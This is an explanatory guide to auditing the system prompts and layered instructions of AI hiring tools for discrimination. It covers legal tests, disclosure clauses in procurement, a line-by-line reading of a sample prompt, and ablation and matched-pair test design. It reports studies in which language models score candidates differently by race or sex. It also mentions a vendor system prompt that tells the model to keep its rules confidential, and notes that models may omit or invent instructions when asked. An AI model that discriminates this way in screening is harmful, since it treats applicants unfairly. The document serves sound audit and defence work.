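# Auditing the Prompts and Instructions of Deployed AI Systems for Discrimination

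## What a prompt audit examines and the kinds of discrimination it looks for

A prompt audit examines the written instructions that steer a deployed AI system and measures how they change the treatment of different groups of people. These systems run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Employers use them to screen job applications, and other organisations use them to rank claims or sort grant proposals. In each case, somebody has written instructions in ordinary language telling the model what to look for and how to answer. The central text is usually the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message and that job applicants almost never see.

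Prompt auditing is a recent practice. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) found that models produced different outputs depending on whether demographic information appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message, and argued that auditors of AI systems should start including system prompts in their audits. A year later, *AISPA* (2026) had "system prompt auditing" in its full title, and *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, listed making these instructions "visible, traceable, and included in system evaluations" as a goal.

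### Where text enters the decision

Suppose an employer screens applicants for a backend software engineering job with a tool it bought from a software vendor, and the tool runs on a model from a company such as OpenAI. The model maker and the vendor are providers, the companies that make the model or the tool. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool to make decisions. Words from all three, as well as from a recruiter and the applicant, shape the model's verdict on the applicant.

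The model maker's instructions carry the most authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build on the model and from users, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Some rules are fixed, and others are defaults that a developer or user can override. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document, so much of it never appears as text beside the résumé, and an auditor cannot find it all by reading the prompt. The model maker's instructions can also change without any action by the employer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted some of the defaults in October 2026.

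The vendor's template comes next and turns a general model into a hiring tool. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested fourteen models on résumé screening, used a short system message like one a vendor might write. The message opens with "You are an HR hiring manager screening a job application" and requires a one-word answer, yes or no.

A prompt's demand for a one-word answer can decide which applicants get through. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models judge 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs under several answer formats. For a backend engineer post, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the standard résumé an average score of 72 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. When they asked for a shortlist-or-reject decision instead, the model shortlisted every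 version every time. Asking for scores can also cause problems, because the cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. A template line such as "shortlist anyone above 60" would therefore be strict with one model and lenient with another.

The employer then adds its criteria, some of which are formal requirements and some of which come from a manager's notes. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, for example, turns job descriptions and hiring managers' intake notes into role qualifications, according to *LinkedIn debuts AI agent to streamline recruiting tasks* by SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff. A passing remark in those notes can therefore become a screening criterion in wording that no person chose. Criteria can also be vague. In *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, Filatova and Zelenchuk (2025) tested an assistant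 on 64 real applicants for a Python backend job, and it scored them on "culture fit" as well as technical skill. If an employer asks for culture fit without defining it, the score depends on how the model interprets the term.

The recruiter's request varies more than any other text. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn upgrades its Recruiter with an AI hiring assistant* gives the example of a recruiter who asks for "an engineer with experience in machine learning and product management". Another recruiter filling the same post may phrase the request differently. Unless the tool keeps a log, nobody can recover what either of them typed.

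Finally, a prompt audit examines the applicant's own documents. In describing the design of such a tool, Roy and his co-researchers say a résumé may contain evidence of qualifications, cues to identity such as a name, and occasionally instructions from the applicant to the software. In a sound design, the résumé cannot change the rules. But the model receives both the rules and the résumé as natural language, whereas older screening software kept its rules in code.

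"Instruction layers" are the texts that together steer one output. They come from the model provider, the software vendor, the employer and the user, who in this case is the recruiter. The résumé is not a layer because it is the material being judged, but an auditor has to know how the tool presents it.

### Why the instructions need an audit of their own

A vendor can change a model's behaviour by adding one sentence to its instructions, without the data, computing power and specialists that retraining requires. If the sentence goes into a shared template, it can alter every later decision the tool makes for every client using that template. A discriminatory instruction in the template therefore reaches applicants at all of those clients, while a prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants whose files that recruiter handles.

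Neumann and colleagues point out that companies deploying a model can add instructions without seeing what others in the supply chain have added. In some supply chains, no single party is well placed to know the complete set. Asking the model does not solve this problem. A system prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested to its customers tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are confidential, and answers from a model instructed to conceal its instructions are poor evidence of what they are. The researchers could write the deployer's prompt for the six commercial models they tested, but they had no access to the model makers' own prompts.

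Earlier approaches to auditing can overlook the prompt. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, written before language models took over this work, described algorithmic auditing as so loosely defined that the term covered very different exercises. One audit of the hiring vendor HireVue looked only at documentation for a single assessment, while Northeastern University researchers auditing the vendor Pymetrics examined source code, data and seven models. Brookings proposed that auditors should have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models. That list suited software that learned its criteria from past hires, but an auditor who follows it to the letter today could inspect the model carefully without reading the requirements the employer typed in.

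A buyer also cannot rely on a bias test of the bare model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several leading models simple hiring tests, with a reminder in each prompt not to discriminate, and found little difference by race or sex. They then added the sort of text a real employer would supply: a company name, a description of company culture from a careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With this text added, the same models showed differences in interview rates of up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Roy and colleagues therefore judge whether the configured system is ready for use, including its screening rules, prompts and answer format. A vendor's certificate for the underlying model does not cover that configuration.

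A prompt audit has to include both reading the instructions and testing the whole tool. An end-to-end test may reveal a gap without revealing its source, and an employer cannot confidently fix the gap without knowing which line is responsible. Some lines also matter legally, whatever their effect. Reading alone is not enough, because a sentence with a known effect in one setting may have a different effect elsewhere. *Prompt Governance?* identifies this as a recurring problem in the research.

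### Two kinds of discrimination

Suppose the employer's criteria include the line "Deduct ten points if the applicant is a woman, because the role involves frequent travel." This is disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. The stated reason about travel does not change that, because a man and a woman with the same record would still get different scores.

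Suppose a hiring prompt includes the instruction "Reject anyone with a gap of more than six months in their employment history." The rule mentions no group, but women will fail it more often than men because more of them take time out to raise children. People who have been seriously ill will also fail it more often. This may be disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A requirement that surgeons hold a medical licence may also exclude more of one group than another, but no court will strike it down for that, because the requirement is justified.

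In the United States, the main statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal laws cover age and disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, and one of its manuals says the statute prohibits discrimination "by motivation or impact", meaning both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Archived EEOC guidance on hiring algorithms (2025) describes disparate impact as a selection procedure's "disproportionately large negative effect" on a basis that Title VII prohibits. The idea goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., which HR-Guide's *EEO* quotes as condemning practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The EEOC now prioritises disparate treatment in its enforcement, according to Spiggle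 Law (2026), though the statute still provides for both.

British law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, a person discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably than others "because of a protected characteristic". Under section 19, an employer discriminates indirectly by applying a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the person complaining suffers that disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Acas, the public body that advises on British workplace disputes, summarises this as a rule that "is the same for everyone" but has a worse effect on some. The EU's equality directives use the same two terms and allow a neutral criterion with unequal effects only if it serves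 a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The American and European terms match only roughly. SHRM's *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?* defines disparate treatment as intentional, while section 13 covers less favourable treatment "because of" a protected characteristic and does not mention intention. That difference could matter a good deal when a model does the sorting. British law also lets an employer justify direct discrimination based on age, but not on race or sex. It has specific rules for disability as well. An applicant whose employment gap came from cancer treatment might challenge the six-month line as unfavourable treatment arising from the disability, without having to show how disabled people fare as a group.

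### Proxies, matched pairs and selection rates

A proxy is a criterion that does not name a protected characteristic but closely tracks one, as "recent graduate" does with age. Proxies can appear in the instructions or in the résumé, and deleting names does not remove them. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a line about membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés was enough to produce bias. The line named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, for some candidates and Georgetown or Emory for others. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested other sociocultural markers in anonymised résumés, including the languages a candidate claimed to speak. A proxy in a prompt can belong to either kind of discrimination. An employer who writes "recent graduates only" out of habit must justify a neutral-looking rule, but one who chooses the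 phrase to exclude older people is treating them worse because of their age.

To detect whether a model responds to a characteristic, auditors use matched pairs, which are two test cases identical except for a signal of group membership. Researchers used this method on employers before applying it to AI models. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, in which résumés differed only in names such as Emily and Lakisha, and employers' callback rates differed significantly. Software makes the same test easy to run at scale. In the race test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, each of the fourteen models judged 48,048 applications (24,024 matched pairs) one at a time.

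A selection rate is the share of a group's cases that the system advances or approves. Comparing these rates can expose differences between groups that matched pairs miss. For example, 200 men and 200 women might apply for the engineering job, and 20 of the men and 60 of the women might have an employment gap of more than six months. If the tool rejects those people and advances everyone else, the selection rate is 90% for men and 70% for women. Swapping a man's name for a woman's on any of those résumés would not change the result, because the rule depends only on the gap, so an auditor who tested only name swaps would miss the disparity.

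### Wording, effect and legal consequence

An instruction's wording, its effect and its legal consequence are easy to confuse, but auditors need different evidence for each. They read the text in force to establish the wording and run a controlled comparison to measure the effect. To determine the legal consequence, they apply a statute to a particular employer, job and applicant.

An instruction's wording does not always match its effect. A model might ignore the instruction to deduct points from women and give the same scores with or without it, but the employer would still have to explain why anyone wrote it. The instruction to accept only the top 10% gives a reader no reason to suspect a racial effect, yet Karvonen and Marks found that adding such a constraint could produce one. Further test runs cannot settle the legal question of whether a court should call that disparate treatment,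 because matched candidates fared differently by race, or a neutral practice with an unequal result, because no person intended it.

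## Finding and reading the instructions in force

Before judging any instructions, an auditor has to collect all the text the model received when it assessed a particular applicant. Asking the vendor for "the prompt" rarely produces all of it, because hiring software usually assembles a new prompt for each decision from parts that different people wrote at different times.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) includes the template for a simulated recruiter. The template instructs the model to act as a recruitment agent and has blanks, called template variables, that software fills with the job title and job description on each run. In the experiments, the wording that changed the scores was in the job description, so an auditor who had only the empty template would not have seen it.

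### Making the inventory

For the backend engineering post, an inventory might look like this:

| Text | Who can change it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker's instructions | Model provider | Model name and version, date, a copy of any published rules |
| Template, including sample résumés and answers | Software vendor | Full text, version number, date of each change |
| Template variables, such as the job description or a cut-off score | Employer, or the vendor by default | The value for this post and who entered it |
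| Retrieved documents, such as a careers page | Employer | The exact passages the software pasted in |
| Stored preferences and memory | Recruiter or employer | Their contents on the day of the decision |
| Typed request | Recruiter | Exact words, time, applicants affected |

Retrieved documents are texts that the software looks up and pastes into the prompt. The software may choose different passages for different applicants, so the record needs more than the document's title.

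Stored preferences are easy to overlook. Neumann and colleagues describe an OpenAI feature that lets users specify their interests, values and preferences, as well as memory functions that carry information about a user between conversations. If a hiring tool has a similar function, a recruiter's praise for candidates from start-ups in March may still influence its rankings in June. Two recruiters using the same template for the same post could then get different results for the same résumé.

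Version numbers matter because the texts that make up a prompt change separately. *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023), a study of teams adding AI assistants to their products, reports that the developers interviewed had trouble managing versions of their templates, examples and prompt fragments. An auditor who combines today's template with last spring's job description may be reading a prompt the system never used.

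The most useful thing a vendor can supply is the assembled request, the complete text its software sent to the model for one applicant, with the blanks filled in. A sample of these requests can be compared with the inventory. Text missing from the inventory suggests that a layer was not listed, while listed text that appears in none of the requests may no longer be in use.

Auditors cannot fill in a missing entry by asking the model for its instructions, even if nobody has told it to keep them confidential, because it can omit a line or invent a plausible one.

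### What a buyer can ask for

There may be no single company that sees every row of the table, and Neumann and colleagues add that the model maker does not necessarily know all the ways others use its model. Filling in the table therefore depends on what each company will tell the next, and contracts can specify some of that in advance.

Federal purchasing rules in the United States are a useful guide to what a buyer might get from a vendor. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for language models that agencies buy: "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires agencies to request four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the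 model, user guides and a channel for reporting bad outputs.

System prompts appear in an optional list, rather than among the four, for agencies that decide they need to know more. The list also covers system prompts that a reseller has added to another company's model. OMB warns that less information is available further from the original developer, and that a buyer who goes through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised the memo for giving vendors flexibility over what they provide and letting them evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

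The Department of Energy has made the option a contract term. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a clause that requires contractors to provide, on request, information sufficient to describe "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". Contractors must also test for demographic and ideological bias, explain how they have modified anyone else's model, and let the government log and audit interactions. Subcontractors at every tier have the same duties.

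An employer could copy most of that clause, but it has two weaknesses for a prompt audit. A contractor can satisfy it with a description, which may omit the one line that matters. The clause also requires advance notice of material changes to architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation, but it does not list system prompts, so a vendor could argue that it can add a sentence to its template without notice.

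The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, paid more attention to system prompts in its drafts. *AI for GSA Contractors*, a summary of the March 2026 draft by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the draft counted system prompts as data the government would own. The firm's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June draft listed them among the ways biased content might enter a model.

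*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause, effective from 19 October, mostly drops the "unbiased AI principles". The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias, and contractors have seven days to report any material change that "materially increases" bias in the outputs. Will describes no duty to hand over system prompts. Contractors may still disclose some, because they must supply documentation when compliance depends on how the model is configured, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

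Under the seven-day rule, the contractor decides whether a change made bias worse, which is what an auditor would want to test. A private employer would do better to ask for notice of every change to the text. It should also ask for the templates and a log of assembled requests. If the vendor treats its templates as trade secrets, an independent auditor might read them under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor cannot provide text it has never seen, so the model maker's row in the inventory may stay partly blank. The inventory should record who was asked and what they answered.

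### What outsiders can obtain

Rejected applicants, journalists and researchers cannot use the contract to get access to a hiring vendor's system prompt. They can also learn very little about it from the system prompts that some AI companies publish, because those are for consumer chatbots. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI posted those of its chatbot Grok in 2025. A hiring vendor normally connects its own software to the model and writes its own system prompt.

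Public-records laws apply to public employers and grant-makers, but not to private firms. Someone turned down for a city job could ask the city for the screening criteria its staff entered and any vendor template it holds. Under the US and UK freedom of information acts, which cover federal agencies and most British public bodies respectively, the body may withhold trade secrets or reply that it does not hold the vendor's text. Government ownership of system prompts, as in GSA's March draft, might have made it harder for agencies to reply that they do not hold the text. For anything else, outsiders need a court or regulator to compel disclosure.

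### Reading a recruiting prompt line by line

Suppose the inventory turns up the following criteria for the engineering post:

1. Prefer recent graduates.
2. Score culture fit from 1 to 10.
3. Native-level English.
4. Treat employment gaps as a risk.
5. Between equals, prefer the candidate who adds diversity.
6. Ignore race, sex and age.

Sorting lines like these into five classes helps in choosing how to test them. The classes are proxies, explicit criteria, vague criteria, group preferences and fairness instructions. Explicit criteria name something a reader can check against the résumé, and vague criteria leave the model to interpret the wording. Group preferences favour members of some group, and fairness instructions tell the model not to discriminate. A line can belong to more than one class.

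The instruction "Prefer recent graduates", mentioned earlier, is a proxy for age. A US federal regulation on job advertisements lists "recent college graduate" among the terms that violate age discrimination law unless an exception applies. To test the instruction, an auditor can prepare pairs of résumés with the same skills and recent jobs but graduation dates of 2025 and 1995, and run them with and without it. Auditors call this ablation, which means removing or changing one instruction while holding everything else fixed. A third résumé, from a 52-year-old who has just finished a degree, would help show whether the model is responding to the date or to the person's age. The auditor should also ask the hiring manager what the instruction was for. If the manager wanted somebody who knows a particular programming framework, the prompt could name it instead.

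The culture-fit line is vague, so nobody can check whether a 6 is correct, and the model may interpret it as some human recruiters do. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2012 study by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that interviewers at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities and style of self-presentation. The matched pairs for this line should therefore vary hobbies and clubs as well as names. In a second comparison, auditors can replace "culture fit" with a written definition, such as willingness to review other people's code, and measure how far the ranking changes.

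A requirement for "native-level English" can work as a proxy for national origin, even though it is worded as a criterion about language. A résumé contains little direct evidence of how well somebody speaks, so the model may infer this from the applicant's name or place of schooling. Auditors can test for this by varying the country of education while keeping the English certificate and the prose the same. Résumés from Nigeria and India are useful because many professionals there have used English since childhood. "Can write technical documentation in English" would be a better criterion because it describes the work.

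The line on employment gaps is an explicit criterion, because the gaps are visible in the dates. It is also a proxy for sex and disability, like the six-month rule discussed earlier. That rule had a threshold, but "treat as a risk" sets neither a length nor a penalty, so the auditor has to find both by varying the length of the gap and the reason given for it. If the model deducts more for a year of childcare than for a year after redundancy, the deduction reflects more than lost experience. As with the six-month rule, the auditor will also need selection rates from a realistic pool of applicants.

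"Between equals, prefer the candidate who adds diversity" is a group preference. It does not specify what kind of diversity, and a model that applies it to race or sex must guess each applicant's group from names and affiliations. How often the preference applies depends on how often the tool produces ties. In a tool that shortlists everyone, as MiniMax-M3 did in Roy and colleagues' test, the tie-break could decide who gets an interview. Testing the instruction requires equal pairs, and then pairs in which one candidate is slightly stronger, to see whether the preference also affects choices between unequal candidates. A lawyer should review the instruction whatever the results, because it can make group membership decisive.

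The last line is a fairness instruction, and it contradicts the one before it. A model cannot both ignore race and sex and use them to break ties, and reading the prompt will not reveal which instruction it follows. The last line also omits disability, religion and national origin, and a model could obey it fully and still mark people down for an old degree or a career break. Auditors can test the line by running the full prompt with and without it. They should not assume that it works, because the models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests favoured some groups even with a reminder not to discriminate.

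### Wording that moves the scores

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested whether the style of a job advertisement changes how models treat different groups. They used six small, downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and DeepSeek. They put the advertisement in the system message. The user's message stated the candidate's sex or race outright and gave no background. The model then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to that person.

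For the sex comparison, the researchers wrote 20 advertisements in "agentic" language (words such as "competitive" and "decisive") and 20 in "communal" language (words such as "collaborative" and "supportive"). They took the words from research on how human readers respond to job advertisements. Women's average score was 6.72 with agentic advertisements and 7.53 with communal ones. Men's average rose from 6.85 to 7.11, a change small enough to be chance. The wording of the descriptions seems to have caused the difference for women, which remained when the researchers hid the job titles and disappeared when they showed only the titles.

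Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language penalises women, but their averages support a narrower claim. Women scored only 0.13 points below men with agentic advertisements and 0.42 points above them with communal ones. The researchers tested the change for women and the change for men separately, and only the change for women was significant. This does not establish that one change was larger than the other, and they report no direct test of that.

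For race, they wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job title. One version used inclusive language, such as a statement that candidates from underrepresented backgrounds were welcome. The other used what they call coded-exclusion language, such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". The average scores were:

| Candidate | Inclusive | Coded exclusion | Change | Effect size |
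|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 | 0.324 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 | 0.742 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 | 0.646 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 | 0.758 |

The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, calculated as 1 − 2U/(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores in the two conditions and U is a count based on how often a score from one is higher than a score from the other. Zero means neither condition tends to score higher. The 0.742 for Black candidates means that a randomly drawn inclusive score is higher than a randomly drawn score from the other condition 74 percentage points more often than it is lower. For women in the agentic and communal comparison, the effect size was 0.309.

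The coded-exclusion wording lowered Black candidates' average score by more than twice as much as White candidates', but White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. Across the six models, the coded-exclusion wording mostly removed a lead that non-White candidates had under inclusive wording. Mistral, however, scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White candidates with the coded-exclusion advertisements, so an employer using that model would have to explain a disadvantage that does not appear in the combined averages.

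In a related experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had the models play job seekers, with and without a stated race, and rate their own interest in each post. When the wording changed from inclusive to coded exclusion, interest fell by 0.73 points with no stated race, 0.68 for a White persona and 1.60 for a Black one. The exclusionary wording lowered interest in all three cases, and the racial label accounted for the rest of the drop for the Black persona.

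These numbers should not be applied to a working hiring tool. The candidates had no résumés, so the models had almost nothing to go on besides the label, and the researchers expect that this exaggerated the effects. The models also matched jobs to people rather than deciding whether an applicant met the requirements. An employer can still use the method by running its own advertisement and a rewritten version through its own tool.

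### Automatic checkers

Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend starting such an audit by counting the words in an advertisement that come from lists like theirs, which a computer can do in seconds. The idea of checking prompts by machine is a few years old. Developers in *Building Your Own Product Copilot* suggested a "prompt linter", like the programs that check code against a team's rules. One of them already had GPT-4 check whether every prompt was clear.

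Newer tools look for bias. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) presents a web application that flags sentences in prompts and responses as biased, then classifies the type of bias. *Bias Ahead* (2026) offers a classifier that flags "sensitive" prompts, meaning those on subjects such as disability, gender roles or national identity, where a biased response is more likely even if the prompt itself is unobjectionable. Its flags are therefore more useful as early warnings than as findings of bias. On the invented prompt, this kind of classifier would probably flag "ignore race, sex and age" because it names three characteristics, but could easily miss "treat employment gaps as a risk" because it doesn't mention any.

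False alarms are a real problem when searching prompts automatically. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) describes a search of 35,784 developers' prompts for cues that could trigger cognitive biases, such as anchoring on a suggested answer. The search did not cover discrimination, but the difficulty is similar. Automatic filters narrowed the set to 5,269 coding prompts, and a language model flagged 239 of them as containing a biasing cue. Only 97 of those actually contained one, so about 59% of the alarms were false. Ordinary programming phrases like "use this code" can resemble a biasing cue. It is also unclear how many cues the search missed, because nobody checked the prompts that the first filter removed.

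A language model used as a checker also has built-in assumptions about what is unfair. According to *BiasGuard* (2025), such detectors lack clear criteria and can be oversensitive. The paper's remedy is to make the detector reason through a written definition of fairness before it decides. BiasGuard checks the text that models generate, but the same precaution makes sense for prompts. An employer can give the checker the five classes above and ask which one each line belongs to and why. A person still has to read the lines that the checker passes.

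### What reading misses

Even a careful human reader will miss some instructions that matter, such as Karvonen and Marks's "top 10%" line. Most managers would type "competitive" and "decisive" without giving the words much thought.

Readers also flag text that has no apparent effect. The job titles in the agentic advertisements included "Regional Director" and "Senior Sales Strategist", which a reader might well flag as masculine-coded, but on their own the titles had no significant effect on women's scores. A line may also have no effect because another instruction overrides it or because the software no longer loads it. An auditor should still keep a copy of such a line.

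Correcting a prompt by judging only how each phrase looks is therefore risky. An employer who did that with the race advertisements would have deleted "seamless cultural fit" and kept the statement welcoming underrepresented candidates, and the gap between Black and White candidates across the six models would have grown from 0.09 points to 1.29.

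## Designing tests that isolate the effect of an instruction

After reading a prompt, an auditor has a list of suspect lines and can use a controlled test to find out which of them change how the tool treats different groups. The test combines ablation with matched pairs. Other things can easily change along with the line being tested, such as the mix of applications or the model version, and the comparison then measures their effects instead.

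### The procedure

The auditor first writes down which decision to test and which groups to compare. For example, the auditor might compare how often the screening tool advances women and men to interview for the backend engineering post. This comparison is specific enough to determine which output to record and which applications to build, whereas "check the screening for bias" is too vague to test.

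The next step is to build the matched pairs. Every application should appear under every group's signal, so that no group gets stronger material. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) built its hiring test by pairing each of 12 applicant profiles with each of 40 names, which made 480 applications. Profiles near the cut-off are the most useful, because a tool will usually advance an outstanding applicant and reject a very weak one under any name.

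The auditor then keeps the model's version and settings the same across tests. A model maker can update a model without changing its name, so the auditor should request a dated version. The settings include temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If the tool runs at a temperature of 0.7 in production, a test at 0 measures a different system. Having the model reason before answering can also affect the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, a small advantage for Black-named applicants nearly disappeared.

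The auditor first runs the full deployed prompt, with every instruction layer, to measure the gap that applicants face, then removes one instruction at a time. Removing an instruction also shortens the prompt, so it's worth testing another version with a neutral sentence in its place.

Removing one line at a time can miss the effects of instructions that work together. In the invented recruiting prompt, "ignore race, sex and age" might cancel the line preferring diversity, and auditors would have to remove both to see how the tool behaves without them. Six lines can be kept or removed in 64 combinations, so auditors will normally remove lines together only when they cover the same subject.

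An auditor needs to repeat every request because a model can give different answers to identical text. A temperature of 0 reduces this variation, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that it does not guarantee identical outputs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) sent each prompt twice to a date-stamped version of GPT-4o-mini to see how much its answers varied. With 200 pairs, seven versions of the prompt and five repeats, an audit needs 14,000 requests. The auditor should mix the prompt versions throughout the run instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that any change on the provider's side affects them all.

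If the tool compares applicants side by side, the test needs to randomise their order. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), every model favoured the first-listed candidate in tasks that asked for a single pick, which included hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) dealt with this by randomising which of two résumés came first. Running each pair in both orders doubles the number of runs, but it also measures the size of the order effect.

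Finally, before looking at any results, the auditor fixes the analysis plan, including the main comparison, the number of repeats, and how to handle ties, refusals and unreadable answers. An audit of six lines and five groups produces dozens of comparisons, and someone who chooses among them afterwards can find support for almost any conclusion. Vohra and Ravikiran named one main test in advance and reported their later additions separately. Keita and colleagues also recalculated their main result under 48 combinations of analysis choices, such as different caps on extreme salaries, and its direction never changed.

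### The two-by-two design

The basic test of one instruction has four cells. These invented figures are average scores out of 100 for the same applications under men's and women's names, with and without the line on culture fit:

| | Line present | Line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 74 | 70 |
| Woman's name | 68 | 67 |
| Gap | 6 | 3 |

The effect of the line on the gap is called the interaction:

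(74 − 68) − (70 − 67) = 3 points

Applicants experience the full 6-point gap, and the employer is responsible for all of it. But the raw gap overstates the line's effect, because half of it remains when the line is removed. That half could come from the model, another instruction, or something else the names convey. Women's scores alone would understate the effect. They rose by one point with the line present, which looks harmless if the auditor doesn't also see that men's scores rose by four.

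The same raw gap could appear even when the instruction helps. If removing the line widened the gap from 6 points to 9, the interaction would be −3, and an employer who deleted the line because of the raw gap would make the disparity worse. For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can do the same subtraction with selection rates.

To show that an instruction affects women and men differently, the auditor has to test the interaction directly. A clear effect for women and an unclear one for men do not establish a difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment with agentic job advertisements found only this pattern, so it left open whether the effect differed by gender.

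Keita and colleagues tested whether an instruction changes the gender gap in salary estimates. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés, added details suggesting a man or a woman, and had five models estimate a salary. One instruction told the model to base its answer on the name only, and another on the entire profile, although it received the whole profile both times. When GPT-4o-mini played an ordinary recruiter, its estimates for the male version were higher by $1,774 under the name-only instruction and $899 under the other, a difference of $875. Across the five models and two recruiter roles, the name-only instruction produced the wider gap in eight of ten cases, but with Llama the gap was larger under the entire-profile instruction. An instruction's effect on the gap in one model may therefore not hold for another. The researchers treat the name-only instruction as a stress test, since it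 may make the model rely more on the name.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* includes an ablation closer to what an employer would run. Its scoring prompt told models to "use the full range and be precise", which might have exaggerated differences between groups. The researchers reran 4,100 résumés on four models without that sentence, and again with a sentence saying that identical candidates should receive identical scores. The average disparity was 0.067 with the original prompt, 0.064 without the sentence and 0.061 with the replacement. More than nine-tenths of the disparity remained after either change, so an auditor who blamed it all on the original sentence would have been mostly wrong.

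### Names and other group signals

Testers can easily swap names without changing a candidate's qualifications, and the resulting inputs resemble what a real tool receives. But a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a difference in results between two names may not be due to race. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but it doesn't remove the effect of class if most of a group's names share the same class association. Names also reveal little about disability and only roughly indicate age, so tests for those need other signals, such as graduation dates for age.

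Memberships, languages and awards can signal an applicant's demographic group more strongly, but they also add other information to the application. Fluency in Spanish is a qualification for some jobs, and an award for Black engineers is also a professional achievement. For a fair comparison, the other applicant needs an equivalent award or a similarly useful language.

Combining several signals makes the group clearer but the result harder to interpret. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". The researchers then separated the two kinds of signal on 300 résumés, using another two-by-two design. For DeepSeek, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary by 1.47%, and the male-coded descriptions raised it by 1.03%. For GPT-4o-mini, the male-coded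 descriptions also raised it by 1.03%, but the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect. An audit that tested GPT-4o-mini only on the combined versions could have mistaken an effect of job-related wording for an effect of sex.

It also helps to check that the model detects the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each full profile, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. In most of the misses, the models answered that they could not tell.

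### Scores, rankings and shortlists

Scoring applicants one at a time suits matched pairs, because neither applicant in a pair can affect the other's score. Rankings are closer to what many recruiters see, but each applicant's place depends on the other applicants and the order in which they are listed. A shortlist is closest to the decision that matters legally, but it gives the least information per run, because a four-point drop in an applicant's score doesn't change the shortlist unless it crosses the cut-off.

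Scoring and ranking can give different results. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) changed racial signals in public résumés and had models score them. GPT-4o-mini's average score for each racial group stayed within 0.03 points of 4.40, its average for the unaltered résumés. When the model ranked groups of five résumés, one for each race, from 1 (best) to 5, the average rank was 1.7 for Black applicants and 4.3 for Native American applicants. However, the five résumés in a group came from different originals, so differences in quality could also affect the ranks unless every original appeared equally often under every race.

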